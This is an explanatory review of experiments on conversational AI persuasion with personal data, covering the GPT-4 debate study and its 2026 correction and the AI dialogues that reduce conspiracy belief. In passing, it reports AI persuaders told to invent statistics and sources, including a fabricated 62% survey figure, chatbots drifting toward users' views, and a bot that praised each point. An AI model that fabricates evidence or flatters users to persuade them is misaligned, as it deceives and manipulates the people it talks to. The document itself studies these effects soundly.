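# How AI persuades people in conversation when it has personal information about them

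## Tailoring a message before a conversation and during it

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, position or opinion. In conversational AI persuasion, a language model makes the arguments and the person can reply. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training for dialogue. The prompt is the text the model receives, which can include an instruction ("persuade this person to support the tax"), facts about the person, and everything both sides have written so far. Each time the person replies, the reply is added to the prompt and the model writes again. A conversation with several such rounds is called multi-turn.

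In the 2016 US presidential race, a consultancy called Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook records of about 50 million voters to decide who should see which advertisement. Microtargeting, the practice of fitting a message to an individual or a small group, has drawn scrutiny ever since. Language models remove much of the labor because they can write a new message for each recipient and keep adapting it during the conversation.

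Researchers usually call both trait matching and argument-level tailoring "personalization". Trait matching means choosing or wording a message to suit fixed attributes of a person, such as age, party or personality, that the persuader knows before the conversation. Argument-level tailoring means answering the specific reasons, evidence or doubts the person has stated.

An invented example shows the difference between trait matching and argument-level tailoring. A woman of 52 owns a corner shop, votes conservative and opposes a tax on sugary drinks. A model that has only this profile might open with: "You have run a business for years, so you know that somebody always pays the bill. Right now taxpayers pay for illnesses that sugar causes. This tax moves the cost to the people who choose the drinks." This is trait matching, which relies here on a guess about what conservative shop owners care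 about. She writes back that small shops will lose trade because her customers will drive to the supermarket. The model answers: "The supermarket has to charge the same tax, so the tax gives nobody a reason to drive there. Some customers will switch to water or diet drinks, and you sell those from the same fridge." This is argument-level tailoring, because it responds to her objection without using her age or her vote. The same reply would suit a left-wing shop owner of 25 with the same worry. It would not help persuade a neighbor with her exact profile who opposes the tax because he thinks the state shouldn't interfere in what people eat and drink.

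Argument-level tailoring can begin with the opening message if an experimenter asks for someone's reasons in a questionnaire and gives the answers to the model before the conversation.

### What the model receives, and when

Experiments have fed models roughly six kinds of personal information.

- Demographics come from a survey and reach the model before the first message. In the debate experiment of Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the list was gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
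- An attitude score is a rating of agreement with some statement, often from 0 to 100. It shows where a person stands and nothing about why, so it fits neither kind of tailoring neatly.
- Stated reasons are what the person writes when asked to explain that score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, added both the score and the written explanation to the model's prompt. For the conspiracy dialogues, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, went a step further and made the believer's written rationale the opening message of the conversation. Reasons also arrive unprompted, in any reply.
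- Personality and values come from questionnaires. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) describes a group contribution game in which a test sorts players into cooperative, individualistic and competitive types. The AI then appeals to duty and collective care, to personal gain, or to doing better than the other players.
- Chat history and past behavior accumulate. In that same game the prompt for each round includes the player's initial choice and earlier contributions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which had people talk to a model about their relationships every day, one condition carried a running summary of all previous sessions, which the researchers regenerated each evening for the next day's prompt.
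- Bodily signals, such as heart rate, need a sensor and can reach the model while the conversation is under way.

### Why matching traits might do little

Trait matching should make a message more persuasive because people differ in what they value, and an argument that speaks to a person's own values should move that person further. Some experiments support this. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found across four studies that political advertisements matched to personality worked better, though the effects were small. But trait matching helps only if different people respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite a body of research in which such differences are rare and political messages move most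 groups in the same direction by similar amounts.

The premise is in fact a little stricter than that. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the audience and $\tau_g(m)$ the average shift that message $m$ produces in that group. The most that matching can gain over sending everyone the best single message is

$$G=\sum_g p_g \max_m \tau_g(m)\;-\;\max_m \sum_g p_g\,\tau_g(m).$$

$G$ is zero whenever the same message works best for every group, even if it moves some groups much more than others. Suppose half the audience are shop owners and half are students, and that a health message moves owners 2 points and students 6, while a fairness message moves owners 1 and students 4. The health message works best for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. If the fairness message moved owners 4 points instead, sending everyone either message would move the audience 4 points on average, and sending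 each group its better message would move it 5, a gain of 1 point. The persuader must know which message suits which group to get that gain, and a model that guesses wrong can do worse than one that sends everyone the same message.

It is unclear how often real audiences resemble the second case. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) cites an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which targeted messages did up to 70% better than the best single message, but Hackenburg and Margetts note that the advantage depended on the issue. Averages can also hide the differences in response that matching depends on. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of how wording shifts views on welfare policy, counts 42 studies that report only an average over the whole sample, and warns that left-wing and right-wing voters sometimes move in opposite directions, so their shifts cancel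 out.

Researchers also disagree about which traits to match. The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that demographics reveal too little about a person, and that GPT-4 would have done better with rich psychological characteristics. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) answers that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes a good deal, and that these are the data campaigns actually have. Both sides can be right, because demographics may be a realistic test of what a campaign can do today but a poor test of what a system with a long chat history could do.

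### Points and standard deviations

Most studies in this field report results in percentage points (pp), the difference between two scores on a 0 to 100 scale. Someone whose agreement rises from 40 to 47 has moved 7 points. The same effect looks much larger as a relative percentage. If an untargeted message moves people 5 points, a message that does "70% better" moves them 8.5, a difference of 3.5 points.

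Other papers divide the shift by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread, and call the result a standardized effect size, or $d$. This allows comparison across different scales, but the answer depends on which spread goes underneath. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report that one group's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points. The SD was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing by the average of the two gives the published figure:

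$$d=\frac{10.9}{(15.6+24.6)/2}\approx 0.54.$$

Dividing the same change by the first SD alone would have given a $d$ of 0.70. The first SD was small because the experiment admitted only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher. So a large $d$ from a sample of believers is not directly comparable with a $d$ from the general public, and comparing changes in points is safer when the scale is the same.

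### What the standard comparisons measure

In an experiment on AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to conditions and compare how much each group's views change. These experiments rely mainly on three comparisons, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran versions of all three in experiments with 76,977 British adults.

Researchers can measure the value of prior information by comparing an AI that has personal information with the same AI without it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, having this information increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method of personalizing added more than 1 point. The information included people's written reasons and attitude scores, and in some arms their demographics, so the figure does not measure the effect of trait matching alone.

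Comparing a conversation with a static message, a fixed text that the participant cannot answer, shows how much interaction adds. In the same preprint, the static message had an effect of roughly 7 points, and conversation added 2.94 points for one model and 3.60 for another. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find this advantage. It tested a generic message, a microtargeted message and two kinds of six-turn conversation on immigration and school policy in the United States. All four moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. Sample size does not easily explain the disagreement, since the study could detect differences of 2 points. The two studies also differed in issues, country and instructions to the model, any of which might matter.

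Researchers measure the total effect of a persuasive conversation by comparing it with a neutral one, called a control conversation, which has a similar form but an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues had people chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Researchers use this control because people selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the second time, whatever happens in between. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after the neutral chats, and without them the researchers would have attributed those points to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose control group had no persuasive conversation, estimated the total effect of four commercial models at between 8.62 and 11.76 points.

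None of these comparisons isolates argument-level tailoring. The value of prior information doesn't isolate it because the "uninformed" AI learns about the person during the conversation. The shop owner tells it about her lost trade in her first reply, and from then on both versions of the AI can answer her actual objection. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of having the information earlier. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) provides some evidence from outside persuasion that the gap closes. Late in a conversation, a generic AI's responses were 41% closer to the personalized AI's starting point than to their own. So the value of prior information could be small even if answering people's reasons has a large effect.

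Comparing a conversation with a static message changes too many things at once. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also takes longer, usually delivers more facts, and makes the participant think and type. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, a dialogue reduced belief more than a static fact sheet did. The dialogue was both interactive and tailored, while the fact sheet was neither, and the total effect combines even more factors.

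### The missing test

An experiment with what psychologists call a yoked control would separate the effect of fitting replies to a person's reasons from the other effects of a conversation. For example, two people might oppose a sugar tax, one because of lost trade and the other because of state interference. The first has an ordinary conversation with the AI. The second also types replies and waits for answers, but receives the ones the AI wrote for the first. Both read the same words and spend the same time at the keyboard, so only the fit between reason and reply differs.

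People notice when a reply ignores what they have just written, and it annoys them, so part of the measured gap would come from the replies being incoherent. Pairing people whose reasons overlap would reduce this problem, as would using a single written rebuttal instead of a live exchange.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a static version of the test for traits. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues, and participants read a message fitted to their own attributes, one fitted to incorrect attributes, or a generic one. The average effects were 4.83, 3.12 and 6.20 points, respectively. The gap between correct and incorrect targeting could be chance ($P = 0.152$), but the generic message beat the incorrectly targeted one ($P = 0.016$). On support for NATO, correct targeting moved people 5.62 points and incorrect targeting 0.96, while the generic message moved them 8.37. A message meant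 for somebody else can put a reader off, and if a test compares only correct with incorrect targeting, that harm will look like a benefit of tailoring. A test using yoked conversations would need a generic arm for the same reason.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of personalization in a conversation. Costello and colleagues list personalization among the features that future experiments should vary separately. The closest design may be in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), where one chatbot follows a preset strategy for five rounds and another first asks what stops the participant from living more sustainably. But being asked that question could affect participants regardless of how the chatbot uses the answer.

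Two experiments from 2026 instead held the arguments fixed within a conversation and varied only how they were fitted to the person's profile. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an assistant argue against an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier, using the same counterarguments for all 407 participants. Explaining them through analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies made a neutral-toned assistant less persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI kept to its assigned ranking and used the same evidence and line of argument in every condition. Framing that evidence around a participant's demographics and values raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds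 of a larger move toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04). One plausible reason the results differ is that a person's values are directly relevant to which stock to prefer, while a hobby is irrelevant to whether a flood barrier needs a bigger budget.

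## Debates in which GPT-4 knew its opponent's demographics

The best-known experiment on trait matching in conversation is the debate study that Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025. In September 2026, the researchers corrected a calculation error. The corrected results still show that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about its opponent. They no longer establish that having this information makes GPT-4 more persuasive, a claim for which researchers and journalists had cited the study for more than a year.

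### How the debates worked

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant answered six demographic questions, including one on political affiliation. The study then randomly assigned them an opponent, a topic and a side. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and in half of the conditions the opponent received the participant's six answers. The topics were divided into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them usually are. This 2 × 2 × 3 design had 12 conditions with 50 debates each. Half of the 600 debates were between two humans, so the study needed 900 people.

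In the first minute, before learning which side they would argue, participants rated how much they agreed with a proposition such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" on a scale from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a human or an AI.

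*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that preceded the article, contains the prompts. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. In the personalized condition, the prompt also listed the opponent's six attributes, with "important!" next to political orientation. It told GPT-4 to use these attributes "astutely" to write arguments more likely to persuade this opponent, but never to mention the attributes themselves.

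Both versions of GPT-4 received the participant's opening before writing a rebuttal, and the participant's rebuttal before writing a conclusion, so both could tailor their replies to the participant's arguments. Only one version also had the list of the participant's traits. Because that list contained no opinions about the topic or reasons for them, comparing the two versions is an unusually clean test of trait matching. However, participants defended a randomly assigned side, so the arguments GPT-4 rebutted were often not the participants' own reasons for what they believed.

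### From a five-point scale to an odds ratio

To measure persuasion, the researchers converted each rating into agreement with the opponent's side. If a participant argued against the proposition, the rating stayed the same. If the participant argued for it, the rating was subtracted from 6. For example, someone who rated school uniforms at 4 and then had to argue for them started with a converted score of 2. A second rating of 3 converted to 3, one step closer to the opponent's side.

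Salvi and colleagues used a partial proportional odds model, which relies only on the order of the answers. Subtracting the first score from the second and averaging the results would be simpler, but it would treat the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and nobody knows whether they are equal.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 25% chance is odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The model cuts the five-point scale in four places and considers the odds of finishing above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. With $Y$ for the final score, $X$ for the starting score and $T$ for the type of opponent, it can be written as

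$$\log\frac{P(Y>a)}{P(Y\le a)}=c_a(X)+\beta_T,\qquad a=1,2,3,4.$$

The term $c_a(X)$ sets the odds at each cut for a person who starts at $X$ and debates an uninformed human. For a different type of opponent, $\beta_T$ shifts the log odds by the same amount at all four cuts. Adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number, so switching opponents multiplies all four odds by one factor, $e^{\beta_T}$, called the odds ratio. The model is called "proportional" because it assumes this ratio is the same at every cut, and "partial" because the effect of the starting score can differ between cuts. In the working paper, a statistical test rejected a constant effect for the starting score but not for the type of opponent.

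The odds ratio for GPT-4 with personal information was 1.812. The table below illustrates this with percentages of people. The percentages for human debates are invented, but close to what the working paper's model implies. The last column comes from multiplying the corresponding odds by 1.812.

| Final agreement with the opponent's side | After debating a human | After debating GPT-4 with personal information |
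|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 85% | 91% |
| Above 2 | 61% | 74% |
| Above 3 | 25% | 38% |
| Above 4 | 8% | 14% |

In the third row, an 81.2% increase in the odds, from 0.333 to 0.604, raises the share of people who end up on the opponent's side by 13 percentage points, from 25% to 38%. The rise is smaller when the starting share is close to 0% or 100%.

Salvi and colleagues compared three types of opponent with a human who had no personal information:

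| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the first of these differences was statistically significant. The intervals for the other two include zero and are wide enough that a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

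The average movements were small. In the working paper, which covered the first 820 participants, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal information moved 0.14 points toward it. Much of GPT-4's lead therefore came from people moving away from their human opponents. The researchers suspected that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing their own arguments before they saw their opponent's. The study can't confirm this, because no group rated a proposition twice without debating it in between.

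### Why GPT-4 was not "64% more persuasive"

The article's abstract gives a second figure, 64.4%, which is the odds ratio turned into a probability:

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812}=0.644.$$

When two people start with the same opinion and one debates a GPT-4 that has personal information about them while the other debates a human, the one who debates GPT-4 finishes closer to their opponent's side in 64.4% of cases where the two final scores differ. The figure would be 50% if the two opponents were equally persuasive.

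The formula is exact only for an outcome with two possible values, and on a five-point scale its result is slightly too high. With the percentages in the example above, GPT-4 does better in 47% of all pairs, the human does better in 29%, and 24% are ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4 does better in 62% of pairs.

Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, reported this result both correctly and incorrectly in the same media release. The release, which appears on Scimex as *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* (2025), first describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, then two paragraphs later calls it "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Gizmodo repeated the second version. But winning 64% of contests is different from having an effect 64% larger. A percentage comparison of the two effects would not make sense in these debates, because the average human debater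 moved people away from the position the debater was arguing for.

People also tend to repeat the more careful wording without its condition that ties are excluded. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, Salvi described GPT-4 as more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time" and called the margin a landslide. That description leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale.

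### The correction

The comparison between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it measures how much the information helped, which the comparisons with human debaters don't. The original article reported a significant difference between the two versions (P = 0.04), as the working paper had, and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reran the analysis because the original had used the wrong reference category. In the corrected analysis, GPT-4 with personal information had 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without it (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.0678). The researchers now write that they cannot "conclusively establish" an additional advantage from personalization from this comparison. They attribute the result to limited statistical power, meaning too few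 participants to detect the difference reliably.

The corrected estimate is consistent with the figures that did not change. Both versions of GPT-4 were compared with the same human baseline, so dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the odds ratio between the two versions, 1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.49.

The confidence interval also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Odds ratios are easiest to handle as logarithms, where a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The standard error is therefore

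$$SE=\frac{\ln 2.276-\ln 0.971}{2\times 1.96}\approx 0.217.$$

The estimate is $\ln 1.487\approx 0.397$, which is 1.83 standard errors above zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% threshold.

How many debates would have been enough? Each version of GPT-4 took part in 150. If the true odds ratio were exactly 1.487, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about 45% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error would have to fall to 0.397/2.8 ≈ 0.142. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of debates, the required number is

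$$150\times\left(\frac{0.217}{0.142}\right)^2\approx 350$$

per condition. Even this is optimistic, because it takes the observed effect at face value. If the true effect were half as large on the log scale, an odds ratio of about 1.22, the experiment would need some 1,400 debates per condition.

So the study doesn't settle how much prior information helps. The best single estimate from its data is a benefit of nearly 50% in the odds, which would matter, but the data also fit a benefit close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger political experiments found a gain of less than half a percentage point from prior information, which is some reason to expect a benefit nearer zero.

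GPT-4 beat humans significantly when it had personal information but not when it lacked it. This doesn't establish that the information made the difference, though it made the original conclusion look plausible even without the faulty P value. One result can fall just inside the significance threshold and another outside it even when the two are statistically hard to tell apart, and here their intervals overlap from +26.0% to +77.3%.

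Salvi and colleagues still maintain in the corrected text that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Having the information multiplied GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent by about 1.49 and the human debaters' odds by 0.843, so the effect was 1.76 times as large for GPT-4. If the four groups are treated as independent, the published intervals give a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio. This evidence is borderline, and some of it comes from humans doing worse with the information, which could be chance. It's safer to conclude that GPT-4 with the information was more persuasive than humans, whether or not the humans had it too.

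The old interpretation has outlived the correction. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which appeared a month later, still present the 81.2% as the effect of personalization. They also used it to decide how many participants to recruit, converting the odds ratio to a standardized effect size of

$$d=\ln(1.812)\times\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\approx 0.33.$$

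The same conversion applied to the corrected ratio of 1.487 gives 0.22, an effect that takes more than twice as many people to detect. Every AI-written text in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment used the reader's profile, so the experiment did not test personalization. But it had people read texts about ten of the debate topics, and GPT-4's personalized texts persuaded them no more than a neutral text did ($d=-0.01$). GPT-4's persuasiveness in the debates did not carry over to this setting, where readers could not reply.

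### What GPT-4 wrote when it had the information

If the personal information did help GPT-4, it did so without noticeably changing its writing style. Salvi and colleagues ran the debates through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological and linguistic categories, and measured how easy each text was to read. The distributions were very similar for GPT-4 with and without personal information. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than the human debaters, who wrote longer and more readable texts, used "I" and "you" more, and relied more on stories and on expressions of support and trust. Some of these differences follow directly from the prompt, which limited GPT-4's length and discouraged it from addressing its opponent.

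The researchers guessed that the difference lay in which issues GPT-4 raised. Salvi gave Dolan an example from debates about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every citizen. GPT-4 presented it to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. This is a textbook example of trait matching, and a program that counts pronouns and emotional words would probably miss it. However, the guess was meant to explain why personalized debates were "significantly more effective", and after the correction there may be no such effect to explain. The example shows that GPT-4 changed its argument to suit the opponent's party, but not that the change made the argument more persuasive.

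To test the idea, researchers would need to record which issues came up in each debate, then check whether Republicans changed their views more after hearing the growth argument than after hearing the inequality argument. The 150 personalized GPT-4 debates were spread over 30 topics, so only five were about basic income.

The working paper also tested whether some demographic groups were easier to persuade in general. The only significant difference was that Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of finishing closer to their opponent's side (95% confidence interval 6% to 141%). The analysis included more than twenty demographic comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Even a real difference in how easily groups are persuaded would not by itself make tailoring useful.

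### Strongly held opinions

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's advantage depended on how firmly people hold their views. Before the experiment, 60 US residents rated a pool of candidate propositions. The researchers dropped those with the most one-sided answers and those that seemed hardest to debate, then sorted the remaining 30 into three groups by how far the average rater was from neutral. In two of the groups, GPT-4 with personal information had significantly higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human did. In the third, which contained the ten propositions with the strongest opinions, its odds were 64.2% higher, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14).

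This result is weak support for Dolan's conclusion that people with strong views are harder to sway, though they may be. The estimate of 64.2% is not far below the overall 81.2%, and its interval is wide because each group had only a third of the debates. The topics were also sorted roughly. The working paper lists abortion, the death penalty and whether to keep the penny in the group with the *weakest* opinions, and school uniforms in the group with the strongest. Salvi and colleagues found that these groupings corresponded very poorly to how strongly participants felt about their topics. Participants' own first ratings predicted better who would change their mind, and people who began one step from neutral changed more often than those who began at either extreme or exactly in the middle.

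### Would GPT-4 beat people outside the experiment?

The comparison with humans is the study's most robust result, but the format may have favored GPT-4. Human debaters might argue half-heartedly for a side they don't believe in, while a language model doesn't have this difficulty. However, how much opponents personally agreed with their assigned side did not significantly predict persuasion (P = 0.22). When the researchers kept only the debates in which opponents argued for what they believed, GPT-4's advantage remained, at +122.8%. The confidence interval for that figure runs from +6.2% to +367.3%, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the advantage very uncertain.

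Time pressure is harder to dismiss. Human debaters had four minutes to think of an opening and type it, and those in the personalized condition also had to read six facts about a stranger and work out how to use them in that time. With more time to prepare, people might do better with the information. The human debaters were also ordinary Prolific users with no particular skill at debating. Later contests, such as the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), set out to fill this gap by comparing AI with expert human persuaders.

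GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at a time, which left little room to develop an argument and perhaps too little for a personal profile to make much difference. In a longer conversation, the profile might be more useful because the model could build a whole case around it, or less useful because participants would reveal more about themselves along the way.

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 realized that it was an AI. Across the experiment, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving further toward their opponent's side. They may have found it less embarrassing to concede to a machine, or they may have decided that their opponent was a machine because its arguments were good. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Accounting for participants' guesses reduced GPT-4's advantage over humans only slightly, to +70.2%.

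### Profiles and invented statistics

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) ran a smaller set of debates that also compared an AI with and without a profile of the participant. Unlike in the earlier design, participants argued for their own opinions, and the profile included personality as well as demographics. It gave each person's age, gender, profession, education, the country where they had lived longest, and their scores on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and openness, from a ten-item questionnaire.

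The AI was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each of 33 participants had six encounters on different topics. Most of the topics, such as space tourism and lab-grown meat, were less partisan than those in the earlier study. Two of the encounters were static messages, one by a human and one by the AI. The other four were debates with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In every debate, the AI had the participant's initial rating and short written opinion. The "simple" version added nothing to this. The "personalized" version added the profile, and the "stats" version added instructions to use statistics and to invent them, with sources, where no real ones existed.

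A "mixed" version combined the profile with invented statistics, using three copies of the model that exchanged messages the participant couldn't see. In one debate about content moderation on social media, the first copy described the participant as a teacher with a master's degree who probably feared that censorship would harm critical thinking. The second supplied a survey finding that 62% of users think moderation leads to healthier discussion. The third wrote the reply to the participant, which presented moderation as a way to let everyone be heard and cited the 62% figure.

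| Encounter | Average shift on a 1–7 scale | Share who moved toward the AI's or author's side |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Debate with statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Personalized debate | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 | 51.0% |
| Static message by a human | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Static message by the AI | 0.72 | 45.9% |

The profile by itself appeared to make the AI less persuasive. Timm and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the personalized AI spending much of its limited space empathizing and restating the participant's opinion, which left less room for facts. But the margins of error are around 0.46 points on the shifts and 17 percentage points on the shares, so every difference in the table could be due to chance, including the one the researchers emphasize between the mixed debate and the human-written message. With 33 encounters of each kind, the study is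 too small to settle the question that remained open after 150 debates per condition.

Even with a larger sample, the mixed condition could not show that personalization works, because it added a profile, invented statistics and a private planning step to the simple debate, and any of these might account for its better result. Planning is a plausible explanation because it let the model select one or two useful traits, whereas the ordinary personalized version had all of them in its prompt. The invented statistics may also have worked better when the model chose them with a particular person in mind. By contrast, in an ordinary "stats" debate about making companies disclose their climate impact, the AI tried to persuade a supporter of regulation with figures on what reporting would cost the companies.

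### Later debates with and without a profile

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of the same question in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They randomly assigned 266 people to read a static statement, debate a standard chatbot or debate a chatbot that had their personal information. Each statement or debate was about one of 50 controversial topics. Participants had first given their demographics, described themselves in one sentence and answered a survey on the general subject of the debate, such as education. Their opinions hardly changed in any condition, though they changed somewhat more with the personalized chatbot.

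The chatbot's own position changed more than the participants' did, drifting toward their views over the conversation. Personal information increased this drift as well. This drawback of personalization was hard to see in Salvi and colleagues' design, because a model that writes three short statements for an assigned side has few chances to concede. Language models learn in training to please the people they talk to, so a model that has more information about its opponent may find better arguments but also more to agree with. In an open conversation, the extra agreement could cancel the benefit of the better arguments.

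No published experiment appears to have repeated the original comparison with a newer model and enough debates to detect the effect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reuses the propositions from the original debates, with GPT-5 and other recent models as persuaders, to track how people's opinions change from one message to the next.

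## Dialogues that answer a believer's own evidence for a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave the AI a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, the participant's evidence for it, and a rating of how strongly the participant believed it. They gave it no demographics, whereas GPT-4 in the debates had its opponents' demographics but not their reasons for their views. After about eight minutes of conversation, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and it had not recovered two months later.

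In 2026 the researchers corrected mistakes in how they had screened participants and prepared the public data, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. The study is the best-known evidence that an AI can persuade people while answering their own reasons for a belief. But everyone who discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI had a tailored conversation, so the study can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

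### Two explanations of conspiracy belief

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a secret plot by powerful people. Psychologists have often explained belief in such theories by the needs the theories satisfy. Someone frightened by a pandemic may prefer a villain to bad luck, because a villain can be stopped. A theory can also offer certainty, make people feel special for knowing what others don't, or tie them to a group. If this is why people believe, attacking their evidence should achieve little, because they have a motive to ignore the rebuttal and even a good rebuttal doesn't remove the need.

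Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief achieved little. The researchers cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. They suspected the rebuttals were at fault. Committed believers often have a lot of information about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a skeptic who has never looked into it. People can also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced a particular believer.

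In their own statements, participants gave different reasons for believing the same theory. One person who thought NASA had faked the moon landings wrote that the radiation belts around the Earth would have killed the astronauts, and that no other country had managed a landing since. Others with the same theory mentioned the behavior of the flag, the missing stars in the photographs or the film director Stanley Kubrick. An article explaining how a flag moves in a vacuum would not answer the argument about radiation. Among people who suspected the US government of involvement in the attacks of September 11, 2001, some cited the collapse of a nearby building and others cited earlier intelligence warnings. One argued mainly that too many Americans had profited.

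A human expert could answer each of these people, but few experts know every theory, and fewer have time for thousands of conversations. The researchers expected a language model to know the theories and be able to hold that many conversations.

### From a written belief to a conversation

The researchers ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in February and March, with paid online participants from the United States. Both studies followed the same steps.

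1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible. On the next page they explained what evidence or events had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, summarized the theory in one sentence. Its instructions were to state the theory as a plain assertion that the participant would agree with, and to leave out the evidence and any judgment.
3. Participants rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This was the focal belief.
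4. A random 60% went on to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The rest had a control conversation.
5. After three rounds, participants rated the same sentence again.

The researchers meant to analyze only people who had described a real conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or higher and accepted the AI's summary as accurate. In Study 2, they described what such theories are instead of asking directly for a "conspiracy theory", because the label might put some believers off. They also disabled pasting so that participants couldn't paste in answers written by another chatbot.

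For the debunking dialogue, the prompt named the theory and gave the participant's rating. The participant's written evidence followed as if it were their first message. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to "very effectively persuade" the user to abandon the theory, basing its case on the user's own reasoning and using simple language. In each later round, it also received the full conversation so far. It could not search the web, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

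### A conversation about the origin of COVID-19

The researchers later released DebunkBot, a public version of the procedure with almost the same instructions. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, described trying it with the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. The conversation shows how the procedure works turn by turn, although Dollman was not a participant in the study.

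Dollman's stated reason was that the Wuhan Institute of Virology is close to where the outbreak began. The AI welcomed Dollman's willingness to explore other views and agreed that it was natural to question such a coincidence, then argued against the theory at length. Over the next two exchanges, the discussion moved to whether large organizations deserve trust, whether scientists are biased and how institutions really work. Each time, the AI first praised Dollman's point. Dollman found the tone a little patronizing and the answers evasive about specifics.

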